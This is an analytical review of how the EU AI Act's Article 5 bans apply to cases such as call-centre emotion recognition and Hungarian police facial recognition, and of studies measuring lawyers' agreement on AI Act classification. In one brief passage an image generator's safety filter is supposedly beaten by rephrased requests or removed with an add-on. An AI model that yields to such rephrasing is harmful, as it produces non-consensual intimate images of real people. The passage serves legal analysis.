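The treatment of refugee camps is much harder to follow. The Commission thinks the ban may apply to an authority that uses cameras and motion sensors in a camp to assess which migrants might abscond, if the other conditions are met. But it says the ban does not affect the use of data about behaviour in camps for decisions on resettlement or employment, because it considers such data relevant. A competent lawyer could well question whether behaviour in a camp is relevant to employment.

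If an authority investigates, the Commission expects the provider and the deployer to demonstrate that the scoring is justified. When two lawyers both find the arguments evenly balanced, the one who puts the burden of proof on the company has to classify the use as prohibited, while the one who puts it on the authority classifies it as permitted.

The EU AI Act bans crime predictions about individuals only if they rest "solely" on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. García Majado's *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* shows that this is narrower than what the European Parliament wanted. Parliament's version would have banned predictions based on profiling or personality traits, including a person's location or past criminal behaviour, and would have covered administrative offences as well. García Majado expected some softening because several member states were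 already using predictive policing tools.

A police force could escape a literal reading of the ban by adding any other input to its model. The Commission rejects this reading and requires the additional inputs to be "real, substantial and meaningful". It considers a system banned if it predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It allows a system that helps officers investigate two suspects who had discussed buying weapons in dark-web chat groups, because the suspicion already rests on verifiable facts.

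The Commission leaves open the case of a private company that the police ask to search national registers, bank transactions, communications data and location data for likely human traffickers. It says only that this "could be prohibited" if all the criteria are met. A bank transfer might count as an objective fact linked to a crime, or only as another input to a profile.

The ban also covers only criminal offences, so it may allow a tool that predicts tax irregularities but not one that predicts tax crimes. Member states classify offences differently, and the Court of Justice doesn't treat their labels as conclusive. A lawyer who knows how the software works can therefore still be unsure whether the offence counts as criminal.

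### Emotion recognition and the call centre

The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025). The Commission reads the ban's medical and safety exceptions narrowly. "Medical" covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, and "safety" covers life and health but not property. The use must also be strictly necessary and proportionate.

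An employer may therefore use emotion recognition to assist employees with autism, but not to detect burnout. Measuring employees' stress is also banned unless the stress poses a specific danger, for instance because they operate dangerous machines. The assessor decides how dangerous the machine must be. Even then, the employer can't use the data for any other purpose. This is also an argument against allowing the bus company's monthly course if the scores were collected to prevent road accidents.

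The Commission's call centre example shows how much can depend on a single fact. In the basic case, software rates how angry employees sound on calls. Each row below changes one fact of that case.

| Change to the basic case | Result under Article 5(1)(f) | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Banned | All elements are met |
| The software rates the callers | Not banned, but high-risk | The callers are not at work |
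| It analyses the wording of employees' typed messages | Not banned | Text is not biometric data |
| It analyses how employees type | Banned | Keystroke patterns are biometric data |
| It reports only that a voice is raised | Not banned | It infers no emotion |
| It rates job applicants | Banned | Recruitment counts as the workplace |
| The aim is to spot burnout | Banned | The medical exception doesn't cover it |
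| The ratings serve only the employee's own training and don't affect the job | Not banned | The Commission's view of training |

Some of these answers have much less support in the legal text than others. The ban doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes this condition from the Act's definition of "emotion recognition system", a term the ban doesn't use, to keep the ban consistent with the high-risk and transparency rules. A lawyer who sticks to the text could conclude that it also bans analyzing typed messages for emotions. The answer in the row about training has even less support, since the Act lists two exceptions and training isn't one of them.

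Small additions can make the case unclear again. The software might convert speech to text and infer emotions from the transcript instead of the recorded voice. It might rate callers but show managers a ranking of employees by how angry their callers were, which would judge employees without inferring their own emotions. Software meant for callers may also pick up the employee's voice. The Commission accepts some incidental monitoring of employees in similar situations, such as aggression detection at a stadium that also films the security staff, if employees are not the target and the deployer protects them from adverse effects.

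A use that is not banned under this prohibition may still be banned under another. If the call centre secretly reads callers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to accept, the Commission regards this as manipulation, which would be banned if the harm is significant.

The ban's purpose doesn't help much with the unclear cases. The Act's recitals justify the ban by the poor reliability of emotion recognition and the imbalance of power at work and in education. García Majado objects that the technology is just as unreliable elsewhere, and that power is even more unequal in migration and law enforcement, which the ban leaves out. Fuller's advice to look at a rule's purpose works badly if the purpose covers far more than the rule does.

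### Facial recognition and the Hungarian dispute

Article 5 bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, unless one of three exceptions applies. Remote identification means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Real-time identification includes short delays, but the Act doesn't define how long they may be. The Commission suggests that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the system captured the data.

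The Commission considers it banned for police to scan faces from a van outside a football stadium and compare them with a broad list of wanted and vulnerable people. The ban does not cover running facial recognition on a concert's video afterward to identify an offender, because this is not real-time. The Commission writes that secretly photographing somebody with a phone and submitting the picture for an immediate search, as a police officer might, may fall under the ban "depending on the circumstances".

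A space can be publicly accessible even if people need a ticket, so a concert hall counts, while a private home and an online chat room don't. A space with an unlocked door may still not count, because a sign or other circumstances can show that the public isn't allowed in. The ban doesn't cover a shopping centre that looks for shoplifters on its own account, but it does cover the same search if the police have entrusted the centre with it.

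Hungary tested these words in March 2025. Its parliament allowed the police to ban assemblies that breach a law against showing homosexuality to minors, introduced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500) for taking part, and let the police use facial recognition to identify participants. The obvious target was the Budapest Pride march.

The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the digital-rights network EDRi argued that using face matching to identify marchers violates Article 5. They say the police can send images from a march to the state's face-matching service and get results quickly enough for the identification to count as real-time. If so, no exception would apply. The exception for suspects covers only crimes that are listed in Annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, whereas marchers risk a fine.

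The Hungarian government defended the law as child protection. The best legal argument for the practice is that officers submit individual images after taking them, which makes the identification retrospective, and Article 5 doesn't ban retrospective use. The Commission's guidelines include a very similar example, in which police compare recorded CCTV images with photographs from social media to identify the organiser of a street protest that nobody had notified to the authorities. The Commission classifies this as high-risk but not prohibited. In a footnote, however, it questions whether the identification would be strictly necessary, as data protection law requires, and cites *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found similar use disproportionate. Hungary's practice could therefore violate human rights even if it doesn't violate Article 5.

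The dispute arises because we don't know how long the police take to get a match, and because it is unsettled what counts as the "place" that the person must have left for the identification to be retrospective. If an officer photographs a marcher on a bridge and gets a name 20 minutes later, the marcher has left the bridge but not the march. A lawyer who takes the bridge as the place would call the identification retrospective, while one who takes the march as the place would call it real-time. The second reading fits the ban's purpose better, since the ban is partly meant to keep surveillance from discouraging people from assembling.

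Nobody has resolved the question. The march went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban, and the police announced in July that they would not take action against participants, so no marcher had a fine to challenge in court. The Commission said in 2025 that it was examining the law.

### The remaining bans

The bans on exploiting vulnerabilities, scraping faces and categorising people by biometric data have similar gaps. All the examples in this table come from the Commission.

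| Deciding words | Banned | Allowed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Specific social or economic situation" (exploiting vulnerabilities) | Advertising predatory loans to people in poor postcodes | Targeting consumers by phone model or size of city | A biased system that harms poor people by accident, until its provider knows and fails to correct it |
| "Untargeted" (scraping faces) | Collecting faces from social media for a face-search service | Searching for images of one specific criminal | Collecting faces group by group, which becomes banned once the result is "functionally the same" as untargeted scraping |
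| "Deduce or infer" race and other traits (biometric categorisation) | Inferring race from a voice | Sorting people by skin or eye colour | Estimating ethnicity from bodily features to count demographics |

The two bans added in 2026 have no such examples, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the 2025 guidelines don't cover them. The bans clearly apply to an app sold for undressing people in photographs without their consent, but not to using a poorly protected generator for lawful pictures. It is harder to say whether they apply to the provider of a general image generator, because the test for its safeguards is vague.

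Suppose a generator refuses every direct request for an intimate image of a real person but produces one for every 200 rephrased requests. Two lawyers who read the same test results could disagree about whether 1 in 200 is "reproducible", whether a filter that fails this often is "adequate", and whether installing a free add-on that removes the filter is a "significant" modification. A company that has measured its failure rate precisely may therefore still not know whether the ban applies to its generator.

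The new bans may also have made part of the guidelines out of date. In 2025 the Commission described generating child sexual abuse material to train detection software as a legitimate practice that doesn't exploit children's vulnerabilities. A developer who relied on this would now have to check whether each country's law provides a defence.

### Turning the bans into formal rules

If the bans are lists of elements, a computer should be able to check them. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, in *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), tried to reduce the original eight bans to a small set of facts. They started with five concepts from their earlier work on high-risk systems: the domain, the system's purpose, its capability, the deployer and the person subjected to it. The lead author then marked these concepts in the text of each ban and added new ones where the five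 were not enough to tell the bans apart. The deployer turned out not to matter. The result is seven questions:

1. In which domain is the system used?
2. What is its purpose?
3. What is its capability?
4. What data does it process?
5. Who is subject to it?
6. Where is it used?
7. What harmful risk does it cause, meaning its consequence, its impact, the severity of the impact and the people affected?

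The researchers wrote the bans as machine-readable rules in two languages, SHACL, which checks whether structured data meet certain constraints, and N3, which uses if-then statements. Their example is a chatbot that impersonates a user's friend to get money. Somebody first has to describe the chatbot in the system's vocabulary. Impersonation is a "deceptive technique", being tricked into a transfer is "impaired decision making", and the lost money is a "harm" of "extremely high severity". The rule for manipulation then amounts to

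$$\text{deceptive technique} \wedge \text{person as subject} \wedge \text{impaired decision} \wedge \text{extremely severe harm to a person} \Rightarrow \text{prohibited}$$

When the labels in a description meet the rule's conditions, the computer reports a breach of Article 5(1)(a). Anyone who runs the rule on the same labels gets the same answer, so the rule removes disagreement about how the elements combine. People can still disagree about each element, because a human has to choose the labels. Golpayegani and colleagues accept this. They found that the bans on manipulation, exploitation and social scoring depend on the results of a risk assessment, and they write that judging the risk takes legal interpretation as well as technical analysis.

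The purpose, data and place of use are usually easier to identify from a good description, but the call centre's transcripts and the Hungarian march are exceptions.

Coding a ban also means choosing one reading of it. The Act prohibits manipulation that causes "significant" harm, but the example rule requires "extremely high severity", so it would miss a scam whose harm is rated one step lower. The Act covers systems whose objective *or* effect is to distort behaviour. The researchers treat distortion only as a consequence, because providers almost never state it as their purpose. The Commission includes both objective and effect, and explains that a manipulative objective is different from the intended purpose in the provider's documents. The two readings could give different results for a system designed to manipulate people that hasn't yet affected anyone.

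The rules also leave out the exceptions, which the researchers planned to add later. Until then, a checker built on the rules would presumably flag emotion recognition that assists employees with autism. The lead author made the annotations and discussed them with the two co-authors, but the paper reports no measure of agreement between independent annotators and no test by lawyers. The researchers call for lawyers and policymakers to check their interpretation. The paper therefore shows which questions a classifier has to answer about the bans, but does not measure how consistently people would answer them.

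### Institutions' readings and enforcement

Public bodies have disagreed about which AI uses the law should prohibit, though these disagreements don't show how the same bodies would classify a given product. For its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission asked the member states whether the list of bans needed changing. Most of those at the relevant meeting saw no need, as did the nine that sent written statements. One member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, but the Commission thought existing EU law seemed to cover the risk. During the drafting of the Act, the EU's data protection authorities wanted to ban real-time biometric identification in all settings, according to García Majado.

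García Majado also found a gap in the wording shared by all the original bans except the one on biometric identification. Article 5 prohibits "putting into service" a banned system, which the Act defines partly as supplying it directly to the deployer for first use. A lawyer who read only Article 5 and this definition could conclude that the Act prohibits a European company from exporting such a system. García Majado rejects that reading because Article 2 limits the Act's scope.

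Court decisions would settle some of these questions, but there are hardly any yet. In the Commission's view, the bans have direct effect, so people affected by a prohibited practice have been able to sue in national courts since February 2025. The Act's penalties began to apply in August 2025, but the rules on enforcing the bans did not apply until 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission reported that member states were still designating their authorities, and the member states told it that they lacked practical experience and concrete cases. No judgment or fine under Article 5 is known from before August 2026, and the authorities have had their full powers for only four months since.

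Courts and regulators have decided similar cases under other laws. In 2020 a French court found that facial recognition trials at the entrances of two schools were neither necessary nor proportionate under data protection rules. But the Commission places facial recognition for school security outside the Article 5 ban, because school security isn't law enforcement. A use that Article 5 allows may still be unlawful, as the Future of Privacy Forum stresses. Lawyers will therefore answer differently if researchers ask whether a use is "legal" rather than whether Article 5 prohibits it.

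## Studies of agreement among legal experts

Nobody appears to have published a study in which several lawyers independently judged the same cases under Article 5, which researchers would need to measure how often lawyers disagree about the bans. In the closest studies, legally trained people did related tasks, either on other law or on the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### The missing study of Article 5

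The closest thing to a direct test is a small part of *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), which evaluates a tool that uses a system's documentation to identify which of the Act's requirements apply. Five experts each judged the risk level of two open-source systems. All five rated one, a hiring tool, as high-risk. For the other, a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts agreed.

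This split may come from a missing fact. The tool had rated the system high-risk under the rule on biometric categorisation. Annex III lists categorising people by sensitive attributes as high-risk, while Article 5 bans it if the system infers race, political opinions or another listed trait. Two of the experts commented that the documentation alone did not support applying the rule. The documentation was thin for both systems. Of the 44 facts it looks for, the tool left 38 unknown for one system and 39 for the other.

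*T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification* (2026) uses a benchmark of 1,035 cases whose labels had no independent legal review. The paper's stated next step is to have two AI Act lawyers label about 150 of the cases and to calculate Cohen's kappa. This would not fully cover the bans, because the benchmark's rules leave out the exceptions in Article 5.

There is indirect evidence that lawyers disagree about at least one ban. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models each turn Article 5 into a tree of yes-or-no conditions, then used a solver to find cases on which the trees gave different answers. The models split into two groups over whether the Act prohibits biometric categorisation by race for law enforcement, and Vernie and Grabmair found the same divide in the legal commentary. The likely cause is the last part of the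 ban's text, which exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". This could mean that police may sort people by race, or only that they may label and filter datasets they already hold lawfully. The commentary does not show how many lawyers would choose each reading.

### What the related studies asked

Four studies measured agreement on tasks that resemble parts of classifying AI uses under the bans, but none tested the bans themselves. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), people with legal training rated how likely it was that fictional high-risk systems complied with the Act. Law students annotated EU regulations for *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy, 2024). *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) had Korean lawyers compare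 model-written case analyses with real judgments for a dataset called LEGIT. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) had legal experts assess passages that software had picked out to explain outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights.

| Study | Who judged each item | Items | Question | What the raters could check their answer against |
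|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marino and colleagues | 3 of 6 people with legal training | 120 documentation excerpts | How probable is compliance with this duty? | The Act's text and commentaries |
| Van Dijck and colleagues | 2 or 3 of 8 law students | 200 provisions | Which words state a prohibition, an exception and so on? | Detailed written guidelines |
| Lee and colleagues | 2 groups, 7 lawyers in all | 300 issues from 44 cases | Does the analysis raise this issue and decide it as the court did? | The court's decision on the issue |
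| Namazov and colleagues, training phase | 4 legal experts | 329 passages from 10 documents | Does this passage support the finding of a violation? | The known outcome and written guidelines |

Classifying an AI use under Article 5 is most like the task in the first row, because raters apply a vague rule to a description and no court has decided the answer. It also involves some of the task in the second row, because a lawyer has to interpret the ban's wording before applying it.

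These studies are small because expert time is scarce. Marino and colleagues found so few available people who knew the AI Act that they accepted annotators with general legal training. Van Dijck's students trained for four to eight hours a week over three months before they started. Lee and colleagues paid their lawyers about $187 an hour, for just under 13 hours in total. At that rate, five lawyers who each spent 20 minutes on each of 100 AI uses would cost about $31,000, so money alone doesn't explain why nobody has run such a study on the bans.

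### Scoring compliance with high-risk duties

Companies rarely publish the technical documentation of their AI systems, so Marino and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write excerpts of such documentation. Each excerpt describes a fictional system in one of eight uses, such as exam proctoring or hiring, and covers one of five duties from the Act: risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, or accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and asked the model to build a subtle violation into the rest. They also told it to avoid biometric systems and anything that Article 5 prohibits, so the annotators had no banned uses to recognise.

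The six annotators were two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and one law student. All six listed regulation as a specialism, but only two named AI regulation. They attended a training session and were supposed to study the Act for an hour beforehand and spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt. They could look things up but not use language models. Each scored the probability that the system complies with the relevant article from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and explained the score in a few sentences.

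Krippendorff's alpha for the 360 scores was 0.651, slightly below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement and attribute it to the subjectivity of legal judgement. It is easier to picture in points on the scale. The annotators gave 56 ones, 85 twos, 65 threes, 43 fours and 111 fives. If alpha is based on squared differences, then

$$D_e \approx 4.36, \qquad D_o = (1 - 0.651) \times 4.36 \approx 1.52, \qquad \sqrt{D_o} \approx 1.2$$

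Two annotators who scored the same excerpt typically differed by a little over one point. The researchers deliberately included both good and bad systems, which spread the scores widely and raised the alpha. If a company's real systems were more alike, so that the disagreement expected by chance ($D_e$) was half as large, the same typical gap would produce an alpha of only 0.30.

Much of the disagreement is systematic. One annotator leaned 0.917 points towards non-compliance and another leaned 0.600 points towards compliance, so their leanings alone would put their scores for the same excerpt about 1.5 points apart. Without these two annotators, alpha rises to 0.786. The disagreement between them looks like a difference in caution, which a company could reduce by defining the scores more precisely.

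However, 0.786 isn't a fair estimate of how well the annotators would agree if they were equally cautious. Dropping the raters who differ most from the rest will usually raise agreement, even if those raters are right. Marino and colleagues kept all six in their analyses to avoid excluding people after seeing the results. It would be better to subtract each annotator's average leaning from their scores and recalculate alpha, which anyone can do because the scores are public.

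The three readers disagreed most about an excerpt on risk management in credit scoring, which they rated 1, 5 and 5. (The paper's appendix numbers the uses differently from its main text, so the excerpt may have been about emergency dispatch instead.) The median rating, 5, was the reference answer for the ten language models that Marino and colleagues tested, so the excerpt counts as very probably compliant even though one reader thought the opposite.

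Annotators can agree on the substance even when their scores differ slightly. Marino and colleagues reproduce in full one excerpt about software that predicts traffic hazards. Its training data came mostly from affluent city centres. The outer neighbourhoods had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the provider dealt with this mainly by adding a warning to the instructions. The three annotators scored the excerpt 2, 3 and 3, and all of them criticised the unrepresentative data and the weak remedy. The annotator who gave it a 2 would have scored it lower, but the article on data governance has "few brightline requirements".

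A score of 3 can mean either that the system meets about half of the requirements or that the annotator can't tell what the law requires, so the alpha can't show how much of the disagreement is due to unsettled law. The instructions also discouraged annotators from choosing 3 when they were uncertain, which may have led them to score some doubtful cases above or below 3.

The benchmark reflects the law as of September 2025, when no harmonised standards or court rulings existed to clarify the high-risk duties. Standards should increase agreement among annotators on matters such as logging, but they will not affect agreement on the bans, whose interpretation depends on guidelines and courts.

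More senior annotators might not have agreed more. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) had three groups identify issues in contracts and measured agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether raters' scores rise and fall together. Alpha was lowest among senior lawyers, at 0.72, followed by junior lawyers at 0.77, and was perfect among the staff of legal outsourcing firms. Experienced lawyers may see more arguable points, while outsourcing staff may all follow the same checklist. Alpha ignores constant differences in strictness, so a harsh and a lenient annotator could still get a high value, and these figures can't be compared with the 0.651.

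### Reading a rule without applying it

Van Dijck and colleagues had students read single provisions from 200 EU regulations, without the facts of any case, and highlight the words that expressed elements such as a definition, an obligation, a prohibition or an exception. "Prohibition" here means any rule that forbids something, not a prohibited practice under the AI Act.

Agreement was nearly perfect for references to other laws, with a kappa of 0.91, and much lower for the categories that need interpretation. The researchers then told the students where they disagreed, without showing them each other's answers, and let them revise. Finally, one researcher resolved the remaining conflicts. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha after each step.

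| What the students marked | Independent answers | After revision | After the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Exception | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Prohibition | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Power | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The students' raw agreement on prohibitions was 95% from the start, but alpha was only 0.49 because prohibitions were rare. Each student found between 8 and 14 in the whole sample.

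The revision round resembles the test for error. Agreement on prohibitions and exceptions improved a lot, so many of the first disagreements about them were probably slips. Agreement on powers and rights hardly improved or got worse, which suggests that the students understood these categories differently. The revision round is an imperfect test, though, because a student who has marked a passage and learns that somebody disagrees can guess that the other person left it unmarked, and may give in to avoid conflict.

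The arbiter was supposed to correct only mistakes and leave genuine disagreement alone. The scores afterwards were so high that Van Dijck and colleagues doubt this happened and think the arbiter probably applied a personal reading of the guidelines. A law firm that has a partner settle every dispute over Article 5 would likewise get consistent labels with little information about which cases were arguable.

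Some disagreement came from missing context. For example, one provision allows traders to keep selling existing stocks produced under old rules. It is an exception only if another provision forbids such sales, but the students saw only one provision at a time, so more legal training would not have settled the question.

The students were also inconsistent with their own earlier answers when they labelled 20 of the provisions a second time, apparently without recognising them. One student matched only 46% of their own original answers about which passages were conditional statements (a kappa of −0.08), despite agreeing well with two colleagues in the main round. Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that annotators often see more than one answer as justified. With only 20 provisions, carelessness or tiredness could also explain part of the inconsistency. A study of Article 5 should give each lawyer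 some cases twice, since lawyers can't be expected to agree with each other more reliably than with their own earlier answers.

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three categories, with a similar level of agreement. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.61 to 0.73, and agreement between individual pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. Van Dijck and colleagues also cite a review of 29 legal annotation projects in which Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.677. Marino's 0.651 is therefore close to normal for legal annotation, and the AI Act's novelty may not be the main reason agreement was not higher.

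### Checking an analysis against a court's answer

The highest agreement among lawyers, an alpha of 0.87, comes from LEGIT. Lee and colleagues used a language model to break Korean court judgments into trees of issues. In an insurance dispute, for example, whether the insurer must pay depends on whether the death was an accident, which depends on whether its cause was sudden, fortuitous and external. Two groups of lawyers separately marked whether a model-written analysis raised each issue and whether it reached the court's conclusion on it.

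The agreement in LEGIT doesn't show that lawyers would agree about Article 5 if they judged it element by element. The LEGIT lawyers were given the court's answer and checked whether someone else's analysis matched it, so they didn't have to decide for themselves whether the death was accidental. LEGIT also excludes cases that leave the outcome to the judge's discretion, such as claims for damages or for pain and suffering, and those are the cases most like "significant harm". The alpha measures agreement on a total score out of 10, half of which depends only on whether the final order matches the court's, so two groups could agree closely on the totals and still differ on particular issues.

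Lee and colleagues compared agreement under issue-by-issue judging and under a single overall score only for language models, not for lawyers. The models agreed more with each other when they judged issue by issue, so the method is worth trying with people. Somebody would first have to write the issue trees for Article 5 without any court judgments to base them on, and lawyers could disagree about the trees as well.

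In the human rights study, the experts also knew how the court had decided, but they agreed less. Namazov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two techniques to extract the passages behind its predictions. The "disagree" in the paper's title refers to experts rejecting these passages, not to disagreement among experts. In the main results, a single expert judged passages from ten cases. The expert found that the passages neither supported nor sufficed for the outcome in nine cases for one technique and seven for the other. Many passages were fragments such as "000 . 8 . on 28".

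Agreement between experts appears only in the training phase, where four experts judged individual passages from five other cases. Alpha was 0.73 for one technique and 0.53 for the other, which looks like a substantial difference. But the majority found only 13 of 159 passages supportive for the first technique, and 8 of 170 for the second. If the experts' individual votes were about as lopsided, one can estimate raw agreement from alpha and the share $p$ of "support" votes:

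$$p_o \approx 1 - (1-\alpha) \times 2p(1-p)$$

The result is about 96% for both techniques. The experts may have agreed equally often on both, with the coefficient lower for the second mainly because supportive passages were rarer. The researchers later stopped having individual passages judged because single passages gave little information about the outcome, so neither figure describes the task used for the main results.

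In the same study, Namazov and colleagues re-examined an older dataset that used court outcomes as reference answers. Its training portion labelled 3,549 cases as "no violation", but only 652 of those labels were correct. Most of the others were applications that the court had declared inadmissible without considering whether there was a violation. A researcher would make the same error under Article 5 by counting an authority's decision not to investigate a company as a ruling that its product was lawful.

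### Asking whether the law is unclear

None of these studies directly asked whether the law left the answer open, and the wording of that question can change the result. Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani surveyed nearly 1,000 law students for *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (2010). The students' policy preferences strongly influenced their answers when they were asked whether they themselves found a statute ambiguous, but not when they were asked whether ordinary readers would understand the text the same way.

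A lawyer who dislikes workplace surveillance may therefore sincerely think that the safety exception clearly doesn't cover the bus company's driving course, while one who worries about road deaths may think it clearly does. A survey that counted only their own doubts would find no unsettled law, even though they disagree. Asking how a competent colleague would read the exception should reduce this problem, because the question is about other people's readings. Lawyers may be worse at predicting other lawyers than students are at predicting ordinary readers, but researchers can check the predictions against the colleagues' actual votes.

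AIReg-Bench let annotators tick a box if they personally struggled to reach a score. They rarely ticked it, although two annotators' scores typically differed by more than a point. Asking each annotator to guess the other two scores would probably have identified more of the excerpts on which they disagreed.

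## Attempts to sort real AI systems into legal categories

Those studies used invented material or material from statutes and court files. Three German studies instead classified real AI products and projects from short public descriptions. They mostly tested the line between high-risk and other systems, because they found only one possible prohibited practice among more than 1,200 systems and startups.

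### Two studies of the draft Act

The two older studies applied drafts of the Act, mainly the Commission's 2021 draft, which contained only four bans. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) comes from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. Its team took 106 systems from a public library, roughly ten for each business function, such as accounting or logistics. For each system, they asked whether it was an AI system, whether the Act covered it, and whether it was prohibited or high-risk. They classified 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk, 42 (40%) as unclear and one as potentially prohibited.

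The share of high-risk systems could therefore be anything from 18% to 58%. The team expected companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk, but its discussions with the European institutions suggested that most could be low-risk. Law enforcement accounted for 13 of the 42 unclear cases. For example, the team couldn't tell whether a bank acts "on behalf of" the authorities when it looks for money laundering as the law requires. Yet it classified Danske Bank's software for detecting money laundering as high-risk under law enforcement.

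Some of the cases the team marked as unclear look fairly easy to classify. The food brand MAGGI had a chatbot that suggested recipes and explained how to peel a pineapple. The team thought this might count as allocating tasks according to personal traits, which the draft listed as high-risk. But that wording comes from the section on employment, and the team noted that the chatbot seemed to be for customers. The 40% measures how unsure one team was, and the study doesn't report whether a second team would have been unsure about the same systems.

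The potentially prohibited system screened people at Oakland airport in California. It used facial recognition to check whether approaching people were approved guests or staff, and alerted security staff if they were not. The team thought that an exception to the ban on real-time biometric identification might apply, but it lacked the facts to decide. The ban covers only uses for law enforcement, and the team didn't discuss whether the airport's security staff were acting for that purpose. Under the Commission's later reasoning about shopping centres, an airport that screens people on its own behalf would fall outside the ban. The Act also wouldn't normally apply to a system used only in California.

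The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* nevertheless lists this system as an "unacceptable risk", without the word "potentially". Researchers who use the database as a reference would copy a label that is more certain than the analysis behind it. The database also lists software for observing employees' engagement as high-risk. The final Act may prohibit that software if it infers emotions from faces or voices, because legislators later added a ban on inferring emotions in the workplace.

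Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) report a rate of agreement in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, which neither appliedAI study does. They used a public database in which German companies and researchers describe their own AI projects. Each week, two doctoral students in computer science and a postdoctoral legal scholar separately classified the same batch of 50 entries, then met to compare answers. They eventually agreed on a class for 514 entries. They classified none as prohibited, 160 as high-risk (98 of them medical devices), 39 as having only transparency duties and 315 as low-risk.

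Before any discussion, all three had given the same class to 311 of the 514 entries, or 60.5%. Hauer and colleagues calculated that random answers would have matched 26% of the time, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of

$$\frac{0.605 - 0.261}{1 - 0.261} \approx 0.47$$

The reviewers consider their agreement very high, given that nobody wrote the descriptions with the Act in mind. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.47 is moderate agreement. The 514 entries exclude 21 on which the reviewers never agreed and 70 that they dropped after discussion because the descriptions had too little detail. If the three reviewers initially disagreed on all 91, the rate of unanimous answers with those entries included would be 51%.

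The lawyer agreed with one computer scientist on 68% of entries and with the other on 74%, the same rate as between the two computer scientists. Profession therefore made little difference to how often reviewers agreed, but it did affect why they made mistakes. The computer scientists struggled with legal terms and references to other laws, while the lawyer sometimes misunderstood what a technology did. Each side recognised high-risk systems that the other had missed. At least one reviewer chose "not sure" for 139 entries, but all three did so for only 3, so most of the doubt probably came from gaps in individual reviewers' knowledge. Because the study had only one lawyer, it can't show how often lawyers disagree with each other.

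The reviewers usually resolved a disagreement very quickly or not at all. The quick resolutions look like corrected errors. Among the 21 unresolved entries, 8 depended on the meaning of "safety component" and 6 on what it means for a system to "interact" with people. One entry described a hearing aid that uses AI to suppress noise. If the AI fails, the wearer may hear very little, but it isn't clear whether suppressing noise is a safety function or just what the product does. More facts wouldn't help much there, but they would help with 4 other entries, for which the reviewers couldn't tell whether the product could overload the power grid.

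Hauer and colleagues left 4% of their last 535 entries unclear, compared with 40% in appliedAI's study. Much of the gap probably exists because Hauer and colleagues removed vague descriptions before counting, while appliedAI kept them and called them unclear.

### The study of 628 startups

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) is the largest of the three studies and the only one to apply the final Act. It covers 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of their products. The Institute classified them in four steps:

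1. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search looked up each startup and described its uses, including the purpose, the sector, the data and the people affected.
2. Five language models (ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinker and Mistral Large) each read the description and a long prompt that lawyers and AI experts had written. Each model chose one of seven labels, which included "prohibited" and "uncertain", and gave its reasons.
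3. The most common label won. In a tie, the program chose the lower risk class.
4. Two human reviewers checked the label and replaced it if they thought it was wrong.

The five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current models would do. The procedure is also a poor way to look for banned uses, regardless of the models. If two models choose "prohibited", two choose "high-risk" and one chooses "low-risk", the result is "high-risk". The program then saves the reasons given by one model that chose the winning label, so a reviewer who reads only that output wouldn't learn that two models had chosen "prohibited".

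The Institute counted each startup once, under its riskiest use. The table compares its results with those of the older studies.

| Study | Items | Prohibited | High-risk | Transparency duties only | Low-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 systems | 1 (potentially) | 19 | Not counted | 44 | 42 |
| Hauer and colleagues | 535 projects and products | 0 | 160 | 39 | 315 | 21 |
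| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 628 startups | 0 | 142 | 147 | 270 | 69 |

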